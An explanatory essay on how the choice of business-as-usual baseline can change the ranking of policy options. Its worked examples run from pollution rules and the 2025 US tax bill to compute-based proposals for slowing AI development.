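# Sensitivity of policy rankings to the choice of business-as-usual baseline scenario

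## Business-as-usual baselines and their place in comparing policies

A baseline, or reference scenario, is a projection of what will happen if a government does not adopt the policy under study. Analysts need one because the effect of a policy is the difference between two futures, at most one of which will happen. In the most familiar kind of baseline, business as usual (BAU), past trends continue and nobody adopts a new policy. Governments use baselines to judge pollution rules, budgets, railways and energy laws, and the same reasoning underlies newer proposals to govern artificial intelligence through computing power.

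Analysts who compare several policies usually want a policy ranking, which orders the options by a stated measure such as net benefit or risk avoided. A baseline is a set of assumptions about the future, so another equally defensible baseline might put a different option first, a change called a rank reversal.

### How a comparison works

To compare policies, an analyst lists the options, projects the outcome under each, subtracts the baseline and ranks the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) describe in detail how to project and subtract. The analyst starts with current pollution, the firms and households it affects, and the rules already in force. The baseline projects these forward without the proposed rule, allowing for changes in population, technology, energy prices and consumer behaviour. A second projection covers the same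 years with the rule in place and keeps everything the rule does not affect the same. The benefit is the dollar value of the reduction in damage between the two projections. Subtracting the cost of compliance gives the net benefit.

Suppose pollution from an industry does $100 million of damage a year today and will do $150 million a year in a decade if the government leaves the industry alone. Rule A would cut the future damage by a third and cost $20 million a year. Rule B would cut it by half and cost $50 million a year. Against the $150 million baseline, Rule A has a benefit of $50 million and a net benefit of $30 million, while Rule B has a benefit of $75 million and a net benefit of $25 million, so Rule A ranks first.

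If the analyst had measured from today's damage instead, rule A would seem to achieve nothing, because damage with the rule in place is the same $100 million as now. EPA warns against this. The relevant comparison is with what would happen without the policy, since conditions would change anyway.

The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they plan significant public spending, explains how to choose between options in more detail. Officials state the objective and what would happen without action, draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist for detailed analysis and then pick one. The shortlist always includes business as usual as a benchmark for the other options, even if it would miss the objective. Officials rank the shortlist by summary figures such as the benefit-cost ratio or net present social value, which is benefits minus costs after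 discounting for time. They then weigh what the figures leave out, including risks, effects with no monetary value, and who gains and who loses.

The British advice is that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", because people and public bodies go on pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. Under the same advice, officials should avoid setting business as usual to zero and showing only differences from it. Absolute figures let a reader see what carrying on as before would cost.

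### What analysts mean by "baseline"

The purest trend baseline comes from climate research. In *Baseline Scenario Concepts*, part of the Third Assessment Report (2001) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), business as usual means that development follows past trends and policies do not change. Energy subsidies and the market failures that lead firms to waste fuel continue, so emissions tend to be high. The *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* (2023), a glossary from California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, gives the IPCC's later definition, which assumes no policies beyond those already in place and social and economic development in line with recent trends. The glossary adds that the term is now less common.

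A current-policy baseline assumes that the laws in force will be carried out as written, including provisions that take effect later. If the law tightens a standard in 2030 or lets a tax cut expire, the baseline includes that change even though it does not appear in past trends. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, works mostly this way. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* describes its baseline projections as a benchmark for measuring proposed legislation and says they "are not predictions". The agency does not try to guess how Congress might amend the law.

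A no-policy baseline excludes existing or planned measures as well as new ones, so that the analyst can measure the effect of a whole package. When several linked rules come out together, EPA recommends comparing them with a baseline that includes none of them. The term can be confusing because people often say "no policy" when they mean "no new policy".

Other analysts want the baseline to be the most likely forecast. EPA defines it as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation", and asks for likely outcomes rather than outliers. If a court order is certain to bring an industry under control without the regulation, the baseline should include that order even before it takes effect. The economist Whittington, commenting on the White House's guidance for regulatory analysis, also treats the baseline as a forecast of future conditions and prefers to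 call it a "dynamic baseline". He complains that agencies keep too much discretion over basic assumptions such as population, economic growth, innovation and climate change. This worry is fair, because two agencies that assume different growth rates could report different benefits for the same rule.

An efficient baseline assumes that people already use all resources well. The IPCC compares it with business as usual and shows that the choice affects cost estimates in two opposing ways. Against business as usual, the cost per tonne of emissions avoided can look low, because the policy also removes waste and saves fuel. But the total cost of reaching a fixed target, such as a given percentage of 1990 emissions, can look high, because emissions have further to fall. Using an efficient baseline can reverse both results, because each tonne costs more to avoid but there are fewer tonnes to cut.

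Analysts also need a baseline when they evaluate a policy after it has started. *What is a baseline?*, an explainer from the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute (GHGMI), says that before a policy starts, both sides of the comparison are predictions. Afterwards, analysts can measure what happened with the policy and have to estimate only the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. EPA suggests finding similar facilities that stayed unregulated, using statistics to control for other influences, or running a computer model. It acknowledges that separating a rule's effect from changes that would have happened anyway is still hard.

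### One case: American electric cars in 2050

The central case in the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* is a current-policy baseline. It projects energy markets to 2050 under the laws and regulations in force in December 2025, including the tailpipe standards for model years 2027 to 2032 that EPA issued in 2024. Battery-electric vehicles make up about 40% to 46% of the cars and light trucks on the road in 2050 in the cases that keep those standards, compared with about 18% in the cases that drop them.

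The law was already changing when the outlook appeared on April 8, 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) dates the final repeal of the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles to February 12. EIA had anticipated the difficulty, at least in its labels. It now calls the former "Reference case" the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warns readers not to regard it as the most likely case.

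A forecaster that April would presumably have expected something closer to 18%, but that figure is not quite right either. The EIA cases behind it also remove the federal fuel-economy standards for model year 2027 onwards, which the repeal did not change, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*. Nor is 18% a no-policy figure, because the rules for model years up to 2026 stay in force. A trend baseline would extend recent sales growth regardless of the law. An efficient baseline would model drivers who pay for the pollution they cause. Even in 2050, when analysts can count the electric cars on the road, they will have to estimate how many there would have been under the standards.

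These differences change the effect a policy appears to have. Repealing the tailpipe standards could greatly reduce electric cars' share of the 2050 fleet when measured against the December 2025 baseline, but it has no effect against the March 2026 baseline, which already includes the repeal. The baseline also changes the estimated effect of a new subsidy for electric car buyers. If close to half the fleet would be electric without the subsidy, much of the money would go to people who would have bought an electric car anyway, a loss that the UK government calls deadweight. If the share would be 18%, there would be fewer such people and more drivers left to persuade.

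The problem is milder for power plants. The consultancy Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026) notes that the EIA baseline keeps a 2024 carbon rule for power plants, although EPA had proposed repealing it in June 2025. EIA projects that power plants' coal use will fall from 388 million short tons in 2025 to almost none in 2050 with the rule, or to about 150 million without it. When a pending rule matters this much, EPA advises analysts to run the comparison both with and without it.

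### A good forecast, a stable effect and a stable ranking

Arguments about baselines often confuse three questions: whether the baseline is a good forecast, whether a policy's estimated effect depends on it, and whether the ranking of policies depends on it. The CBO's disclaimer about prediction concerns only the first. Congress may well amend a law next year, which would make a projection that ignored the possibility wrong, but the projection would still show what a bill would change in current law.

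Estimated effects nearly always depend on the baseline. CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as one reason the agency's estimates for a single policy option can differ from one year to the next, since it measures each option against its latest projections, which change. Advocates can also use this dependence to favor their position. The UK government warns officials that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look unduly attractive, and that understating them does the opposite.

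A ranking can stay the same after a large change in the estimated effects and reverse after a small one. Suppose that the industry in the invented example grows faster than expected, so that damage without any rule would reach $300 million. Rule A would then have a net benefit of $80 million and rule B one of $100 million, so B would rank first. The two rules tie when baseline damage is $180 million, which is the switching value for this pair. (The UK government uses the term for the point at which an option stops being value for money.) An analyst who predicts $150 million when the true figure is $175 million is off by $25 million but still ranks the rules correctly. One who predicts $175 million when the true figure is $185 million is off by only $10 million but picks the wrong rule, though the mistake costs less than $1 million a year.

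The ranking also depends on the measure used. In this example, rule A has a higher benefit-cost ratio than rule B at every level of baseline damage, with 2.5 against 1.5 in the original case and 5 against 3 in the high-growth case. If doing nothing is an option, it ranks first whenever baseline damage is below $60 million, because neither rule's benefits would then cover its costs.

EPA tells analysts to compare all options with the same baseline and to consider which influences might change the rank order. It prefers a single baseline in most cases but describes one exception, a 2019 rule that repealed a 2015 definition of which waters federal law protects. The agency used several baselines for that rule because nobody knew how many states would keep applying the 2015 standard on their own, and the number greatly changed both the costs avoided and the benefits lost. An earlier edition of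 the guidelines, EPA (2010), offered another option, which was to attach probabilities to a range of baselines and report the chance that the policy produces a net benefit.

### Computing power and the options for governing AI

Data centres already have a large effect on energy baselines. In its main case, EIA assumes that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040. In its high-demand case, the exponential growth lasts until 2050, servers use power more intensively, and efficiency improves only at its historical rate. As a result, data-centre servers use 84% more electricity in 2050 than in the main case. Anyone comparing policies for AI itself has to project the same kind of growth and its effect on the models' abilities and dangers.

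The usual starting point is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year at that speed to reach 10^26 operations, a figure that has served as a regulatory threshold.

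Capability depends on algorithmic progress as well as compute, since better methods reduce the compute needed to reach the same level. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient since that date, a run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26. Capability can therefore keep rising while training compute stays flat. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

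Regulators turned to chips and data centres largely because compute can be measured. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who evades a threshold by using less compute will generally get a weaker, less risky model. Large runs are expensive, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and want it used as a first filter, with safeguards then chosen based on tests of the model.

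Compute governance is policy that monitors, limits or directs AI development through computing power. Its mildest form is the reporting threshold, which requires developers to tell the government about models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report their security measures and safety test results. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest models pass the US threshold about 20 months after the EU one, so the number of models either rule covers depends heavily on the baseline.

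Stricter proposals aim to deliberately slow the development of the most capable systems, an approach called pacing. A cap on compute would forbid training runs above a set size or limit how many chips a developer may use. It has no effect until developers would otherwise have exceeded it, and from then on algorithmic progress weakens its effect. A cap may also create an overhang, a store of unused chips or methods that lets developers catch up quickly if the limit ends. Limits on research would slow algorithmic progress itself, such as by restricting experiments on more efficient training. They are harder to enforce because ideas leave no trace comparable to a data centre's power supply. A release delay would let a developer finish a model but require it to wait before offering the model to the public. This gives others time to prepare without necessarily slowing work inside the company.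 Treaties would extend any of these measures across borders. To estimate what a treaty adds, an analyst needs a baseline for each country that might sign it and each that would stay out.

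## When a change of baseline reverses a ranking

The two invented pollution rules swap ranks when baseline damage passes $180 million a year. Many other changes of baseline would leave a ranking unchanged, and simple algebra shows which ones. Let V(a,b) be the value of option *a* under baseline *b* on the analyst's chosen measure, with higher values better.

### When the baseline cancels out

Suppose the value splits into a part that depends only on the option and a part that depends only on the baseline:

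V(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)

To compare options 1 and 2 under the same baseline, the analyst subtracts one value from the other:

V(1,b) − V(2,b) = [f(1) + g(b)] − [f(2) + g(b)] = f(1) − f(2)

The baseline term g(b) cancels out, so if option 1 leads by $10 million under one baseline, it leads by $10 million under all of them. A different baseline may make every option look better or worse by the same amount, so the ranking cannot change.

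A rank reversal therefore needs an interaction between option and baseline: the change of baseline has to affect the value of one option more than the other's. An interaction alone is still not enough. If the pollution rules cost nothing, each would be worth a fixed share of baseline damage, a third for rule A and a half for rule B. B's lead would grow with the damage but never change sign. The costs make the difference. With baseline damage of D million dollars a year, B's lead over A is

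(D/2 − 50) − (D/3 − 20) = D/6 − 30

which is negative at low damage and positive at high damage. The benefits grow with D and the costs do not, so a dirtier baseline favors the rule that cuts more and costs more.

Sometimes people who change the baseline change only the benchmark and leave their predictions for each option alone. Each option's effect is then its predicted outcome minus the same benchmark, which has the additive form, so the ranking stays the same. It stays the same even if an analyst makes the mistake EPA warns against and measures from today's damage of $100 million. Rule A's net benefit falls from $30 million to minus $20 million, and rule B's falls from $25 million to minus $25 million. Both rules now appear to cost more than they are worth, but A is still $5 million ahead.

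At other times people change their beliefs about the world, for instance by assuming that the industry will grow faster. The outcome of each option then changes too, often by a different amount, and the ranking may reverse.

### Finding the switching value

If a ranking can reverse, the analyst needs to know how far the baseline has to move before it does. The analyst can find this by treating the uncertain assumption as a variable, writing one option's lead as a function of it, and solving for the value at which the lead is zero. For the pollution rules, the lead is D/6 − 30, which is zero at D = 180.

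*Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, applies the method to a single option called Willow. Willow has benefits of £3,540,000 and running costs of £958,000, both discounted to present values, and an initial investment of £2,000,000. Its net value reaches zero when the investment costs £3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000, so Willow stops being worthwhile if the investment runs about 29% over budget. Officials can also find this figure by trial and error in a spreadsheet, which is often the only practical way when a model has no simple formula.

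HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) suggests that officials also ask what value would make the preferred option less attractive than another on the shortlist. That value may be much closer to the original estimate than the break-even value is. Suppose a rival to Willow has a net value of £400,000 that does not depend on Willow's investment cost. The rival ranks first once Willow's investment cost exceeds £2,182,000, an overrun of 9%. For overruns between 9% and 29%, Willow would still be worth having but would no longer be the best choice.

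The analyst then compares the switching value with the range of plausible baselines. If it lies well outside the range, the ranking holds and nobody needs to settle which baseline is right. If it lies inside, better evidence about the baseline could change the decision.

A ranking may reverse more than once as an assumption varies, so that one option comes first at low and high values but not in between. When several assumptions are uncertain, the switching value for one depends on the others. If rule B costs $40 million instead of $50 million, the pollution rules tie at damage of $120 million; if it costs $60 million, they tie at $240 million. An analyst who varies only the damage may see a comfortable margin that a modest error in the cost could eliminate.

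### Reversals that come from the measure

A ranking can also reverse when the underlying values are perfectly additive, if the analyst ranks by something other than those values, often a ratio. Suppose two flood schemes need the same $10 million access road. Apart from the road, the small scheme has benefits of $30 million and costs of $10 million, and the large one has benefits of $100 million and costs of $50 million. If the government will build the road anyway, the road belongs in the baseline, and the benefit-cost ratios are 3 for the small scheme and 2 for the large one. If not, each scheme's costs include the road, the ratios fall to 1.5 and 1.67, and the large scheme ranks first. The large scheme's net benefit is $30 million higher in both cases. The order of the ratios changes because the road doubles the cost of the small scheme but adds only a fifth to the cost of the large one.

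The ratio also depends on whether changes in emissions count as benefits or costs. HM Treasury notes that when some options raise carbon emissions and others reduce them, officials can use either method, and that the choice affects the ratio but not the net value. Take an option with benefits of £100 million, costs of £50 million and extra emissions that do £20 million of damage. Its ratio is 100/70, or 1.43, if the damage counts as a cost, and 80/50, or 1.6, if it counts as a negative benefit. A rival with a ratio of 1.5 would rank first in the former case and second in the latter. The baseline matters because it determines whether an option raises or reduces emissions.

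Fixed targets can reverse a choice in another way. Suppose a country must reduce its emissions to 100 million tonnes, and can choose between a cheap measure that cuts 30 million tonnes and an expensive one that cuts 60 million. If the baseline is 120 million tonnes, both measures meet the target and the cheap one is preferred, but if it is 150 million, only the expensive one meets the target. The choice changes even though each measure cuts the same amount under both baselines, because the measures are judged on whether they meet the target and not on how close they come. HM Treasury warns against judging ratios in a similar way, telling officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio falls below a set level such as two.

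A test of computer programs that plan delivery routes shows the same contrast between levels and order. In *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) scored each program by how close its solutions came, over time, to a reference value for each problem. A negative score meant that a run had, on balance, beaten the reference. When they updated 54 of the 212 reference values, the scores changed and none remained negative, but the programs stayed in the same order. Applying an acceptance threshold, which treats a poor solution as no solution, reversed one of the orderings. The update to the reference values could also have changed the order, because the scores used relative gaps, which do not shift by a constant when the reference changes.

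### The 2025 US tax bill

Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act extended them, added new ones, and made large spending cuts. The dispute over its cost was about which baseline to use.

In American budget debates, CBO's usual baseline is called "current law". A "current-policy" baseline instead assumes that Congress will extend expiring provisions, as Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains. CBO (2025) scored the Senate's June 27 draft against a current-policy baseline, in which the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee treated 26 provisions of the 2017 tax act as extended. It estimated that the draft would reduce deficits by $508 billion over 2025–2034. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns against deficits, put the same draft on a current-law basis in *CBO Score Shows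 Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* and found that it would increase deficits by $3,253 billion before interest.

CBO (2025) estimated that the final law would add $3,394 billion to deficits relative to current law. Accounting Today's *Trump tax law to add $3.4 trillion to US deficits, CBO says* reports that CBO also estimated a $366 billion reduction relative to current policy. The difference between the two estimates is $3,760 billion, nearly the same as the $3,761 billion difference for the Senate draft.

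That match is less meaningful than it looks because CRFB calculated its total by adding the value of the extended tax cuts to CBO's score. But CBO itself produced both scores of the final law, as well as two rounded figures for the draft's tax section that also differ by about $3.8 trillion.

The gap is the same because a bill's score is the deficit with the bill minus the deficit in the baseline. The government would collect the same taxes under the bill whichever baseline CBO used, so changing the baseline moves every bill's score by the same amount. Bloomberg Government's *CBO Says GOP Tax Bill Would Add $2.4 Trillion to US Deficits* (2025) gives the House-passed version a current-law score of $2.42 trillion, so its current-policy score is that figure minus $3.76 trillion.

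| Option | Change in deficits, current-law baseline | Change in deficits, current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pass nothing and let the tax cuts expire | 0 | −$3.76 trillion |
| House-passed bill | +$2.42 trillion | −$1.34 trillion |
| Senate draft of June 27 | +$3.25 trillion | −$0.51 trillion |
| Law as enacted | +$3.39 trillion | −$0.37 trillion |
| Extend the 26 provisions and do nothing else | +$3.76 trillion | 0 |

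The bills rank in the same order in both columns, and in each the enacted law adds about $140 billion more to deficits than the Senate draft. Changing the baseline moves only the zero point, so it doesn't affect which bill borrows least, but it does change the answer to whether the law pays for itself.

Senate Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but does not allow a bill to widen the deficit beyond the ten-year budget period. Senator Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the tax section would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits by 2034, and whether it would add to them in later years. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) reports that it would do both when measured against current law, increasing deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion by 2034. The letter's footnotes show that against the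 Senate's baseline, the section would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not add to them in later years.

The choice of baseline therefore decided which bills the Senate could pass by simple majority. Brookings notes that with a current-law baseline, senators would have had to offset the cost of the extension in later years or let it lapse within the decade. The current-policy baseline let them make the tax cuts permanent. VerBruggen's *A Better Byrd Rule* describes this step as a break with standard practice that violated no written rule. The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling* reports that Democrats challenged it without success.

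Comparing bills scored against different baselines is an easy mistake to make. In June 2025, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the Senate's tax proposals would cost $441.5 billion and the House's $3.8 trillion. PLANSPONSOR's *Senate Tax Bill Seems Cheaper Than House Version* traced the difference to the baselines, which were current policy for the Senate and current law for the House. In the notation above, the comparison still includes g(b₁) − g(b₂), the difference between the two baselines, which doesn't depend on either bill. When CRFB's *Senate Proposes $4.2 Trillion of Tax Cuts* measured both against current law, the Senate's plan cost $4.2 trillion and the House's $3.7 trillion. Against current policy, the House plan would have cost roughly nothing.

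A ranking can reverse when a change of baseline shifts some options more than others, and the tax bill has two examples. The first is among provisions of the Senate plan. On current law, CRFB puts the cost of the income tax rate cuts at $2,203 billion and that of the larger child tax credit at $817 billion. Against the Senate's baseline, PLANSPONSOR reports $83 billion for the rate cuts and $124 billion for the credit, so the rate cuts become the cheaper item. That baseline already included most of the cost of both, but far more of the cost of the rate cuts. It did not reduce the reported cost of new tax breaks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Senate-Passed Reconciliation Bill Budget, Economic, and Distributional Effects* (2025) notes that the official estimates scored some changes against current law and others against current policy.

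The other reversal depends on what future Congresses do. Both plans contained temporary tax cuts, but the House plan had many more. If Congress later made all of them permanent, CRFB estimates that the cost would rise to $4.8 trillion for the Senate plan and $5.2 trillion for the House plan, making the Senate plan cheaper. The ranking reverses because permanence adds only about $0.6 trillion to the Senate plan but $1.5 trillion to the House plan. If p is the share of this extra cost that Congress eventually takes on, the plans tie when 4.2 + 0.6p = 3.7 + 1.5p, or when p is about 56%. For anyone who expects Congress to extend most expiring tax cuts, as it did in 2025, the Senate plan would therefore be the cheaper one, the opposite of the ranking by official current-law totals.

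Baselines with the same label can differ. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), from the White House budget office, also scores the law against "current policy" and finds savings of $1.4 trillion through 2035. OMB values the tax cuts it moves into the baseline at $5.8 trillion, compared with $3.76 trillion in CBO's scores. OMB's period is one year longer, but that explains only about $0.7 trillion of the difference. The rest must come from different estimates or a different set of tax cuts, so OMB's and CBO's savings are not comparable.

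### Two ways to delay an AI capability

In proposals to slow AI, the baseline is a belief about how fast the technology would otherwise advance. Changing that belief changes what each option is expected to achieve, whereas the baseline in the tax case was mostly a benchmark.

Suppose that effective compute must grow a millionfold from today's models before a dangerous capability appears. Training compute grows 4x a year, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate. Option A limits compute and halves its logarithmic growth rate, so that it grows 2x a year. Option B limits research and halves the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress. The option that delays the capability by more years ranks higher.

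Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Compute growth of 4x a year is log₁₀ 4, or 0.602 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms improve 3x a year, they add 0.477, for a total of 1.079, and the capability arrives in 6/1.079 = 5.56 years. Option A reduces the compute term to 0.301 and the total to 0.778, so the capability arrives in 7.71 years, a delay of 2.15 years. Option B reduces the algorithmic term to 0.239 and the total to 0.841, so the capability arrives in 7.14 years, a delay of 1.58 years. If algorithms improve 6x a year instead, they add 0.778, and the same steps give the results in the lower half of the table.

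| Algorithmic progress | Option | Total growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to arrival | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | None | 1.079 | 5.56 | – |
| 3x a year | A: halve compute growth | 0.778 | 7.71 | 2.15 |
| 3x a year | B: halve algorithmic progress | 0.841 | 7.14 | 1.58 |
| 6x a year | None | 1.380 | 4.35 | – |
| 6x a year | A: halve compute growth | 1.079 | 5.56 | 1.21 |
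| 6x a year | B: halve algorithmic progress | 0.991 | 6.05 | 1.71 |

The order reverses. To find the switching value, let c be the logarithmic growth rate of compute and p that of algorithmic progress. Option A halves c, leaving total growth of c/2 + p, while option B halves p, leaving c + p/2. The better option is the one that halves the larger rate, because it leaves less growth and so causes the longer delay. Option A is therefore better when p is smaller than c, and the options tie when the two rates are equal, which here means algorithms also improve 4x a year.

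This condition does not depend on the capability being six orders of magnitude away. If it were only three away, every delay in the table would be half as long, but the ranking would be the same. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how close the danger is and still agree on which option is better.

The reversal also depends on option B cutting algorithmic progress by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. If B instead removed a fixed 0.239 orders of magnitude of growth a year, as it does in the 3x case, option A would lead at any rate of algorithmic progress, because A always removes 0.301. In the 6x case, A would give 1.21 years of delay and B would give 0.91.

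A fixed target would change the comparison again. If defenses against the capability will be ready in six years, both options delay it long enough in the 3x case, and a government might take the cheaper one. In the 6x case, only option B delays it long enough, by a margin of about three weeks.

### When structure matters more than growth rates

The calculation so far assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute grows more slowly. That may be wrong, since researchers need computing power to try out new methods. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, option A halves both sources of growth. In the 6x case, total growth falls from 1.380 to 0.690 orders of magnitude a year, and the time to arrival doubles from 4.35 years to 8.69. Option A then causes a delay of 4.35 years, which is again the longer delay, compared with 1.71 years for option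 B.

Linking algorithmic progress to compute lengthens option A's delay by 3.13 years, whereas moving from 3x to 6x shortened it by only 0.94. With the link, option A halves both sources of growth and option B halves only one, so A leads at every rate of algorithmic progress. There is then no switching value, and a better estimate of that rate would no longer help anyone choose between the options.

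A much weaker link is enough to restore option A's lead in the 6x case. The options tie if halving compute growth slows algorithmic progress by about 11%, from 6x to 4.9x a year, and A leads if the slowdown is larger. If the slowdown is a quarter, the switching value rises from 4x a year to 16x. Option B would benefit if slower research also discouraged companies from buying chips, because B would then reduce both sources of growth too. If both effects were fully proportional, the options would tie.

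Modelers distinguish uncertainty about the values that go into a model from uncertainty about the relationships inside it. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, call these parametric and structural uncertainty, and note that parametric uncertainty is much easier to study. They tested energy policies under thousands of combinations of inputs, including growth in electricity demand up to 20% faster or slower than projected, but they used only one model, in which investors compare the lifetime costs of different power plants. Other models have investors maximize profit, which would probably make renewable energy less attractive to cautious investors, and varying demand growth in the first model would not reveal that difference.

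The AI example has the same problem. An analyst who tried every rate of algorithmic progress from 2x to 20x, but always assumed that it was independent of compute, would report a switching value of exactly 4x. The arithmetic would be right, but in the 6x case even a weak link between compute and algorithms would make the recommendation wrong. It is safer to calculate the switching value under each plausible structure before refining the growth rate.

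## How a trend is turned into a baseline

The pollution and AI examples took growth rates as given. Analysts have to estimate them from past data, and careful analysts can draw very different baselines from much the same data. *Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy* (Clapp and Prag, 2012) cites projections of Mexico's 2030 emissions that varied by over 80%, partly because the modelers counted different gases. It lists the choices behind such a projection, including the start year, the sources covered, the assumed drivers, the policies included and the model. A baseline for AI involves much the same choices.

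### What to measure

An analyst could describe AI progress by training compute, test scores, the length of the tasks that models complete, or revenue, but these measures do not move together. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), compares two measures. One is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text (lower is better) before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and write code. The other is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to combine results from many tests on one scale.

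A Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss (about 0.904, about 0.904 and 0.902), but their index scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. An analyst who tracked loss would see almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3 and rank GPT-4.5 ahead of both. A rule that limited how low loss could go would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

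Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which each extra point stands for the same amount of improvement. So whether progress is "accelerating" depends partly on what the analyst plots. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. If the horizon goes from one hour to two and then four in successive years, it is accelerating when measured in hours but growing steadily when measured in doublings. The better choice for a baseline is the quantity that the policy's costs or benefits depend on, such as compute for a question about electricity supply, or task length for a question about when AI could run a long cyberattack unaided.

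A trend can also shift because the way it is measured changes. When METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons with more tasks and new testing software, most estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the growth trend shifted a little. A baseline built on that trend would have shifted too, even though the models were the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

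### How much history to use

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses only models from 2024 and 2025 and finds a doubling about every 3.5 months. Both windows are defensible, since the longer one has more data and averages out chance variation between releases, while the shorter one excludes models built with methods that developers have since replaced.

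If H₀ is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 7 months (d = 7), then after five years, or 60 months, it reaches 2^(60/7), or about 380 hours, which is between nine and ten weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.5 months (d = 3.5), it reaches 2^(60/3.5), or about 145,000 hours, which is 72 years of full-time work. The two baselines differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 380 after five.

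The post also includes a third projection, in which growth slows back to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. One fast year followed by four slow ones would give about 1,250 hours, or roughly seven months of work. That is much closer to the slow projection than the fast one, so how long the fast growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is.

### The shape of the curve

The analyst next needs a formula that extends the data. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor every year. A saturating curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. In an accelerating curve, the growth rate rises over time. The most extreme kind, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

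Early data rarely show whether growth has a ceiling. Suppose a technology has doubled every year and now stands at 10% of its maximum. An exponential curve through that point gives 5% last year and 2.5% the year before, while the standard S-shaped curve gives 5.3% and 2.7%. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Five years from now, the S-curve reaches 78% of the maximum, and the exponential reaches an impossible 320%.

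Researchers can compare trend shapes by fitting each one to early data and checking how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four capability series. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series, checked how well they predicted the following months, and repeated the test after adding each new data point. The evidence for acceleration was strong in three of the series (the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index). The best fit across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth series, based on coding tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

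Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Its main test also covered predictions only six months ahead. Curves that agree over six months can differ widely after five years, so someone building a long-term baseline has to choose between them on other grounds, mainly by asking what causes the growth and how long that cause can last.

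### Limits, policies and the range

Some limits on extending a trend are arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. If the two companies started at 20% and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, their share would rise by a third each year, passing 80% after five years and reaching 100% a few months later. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

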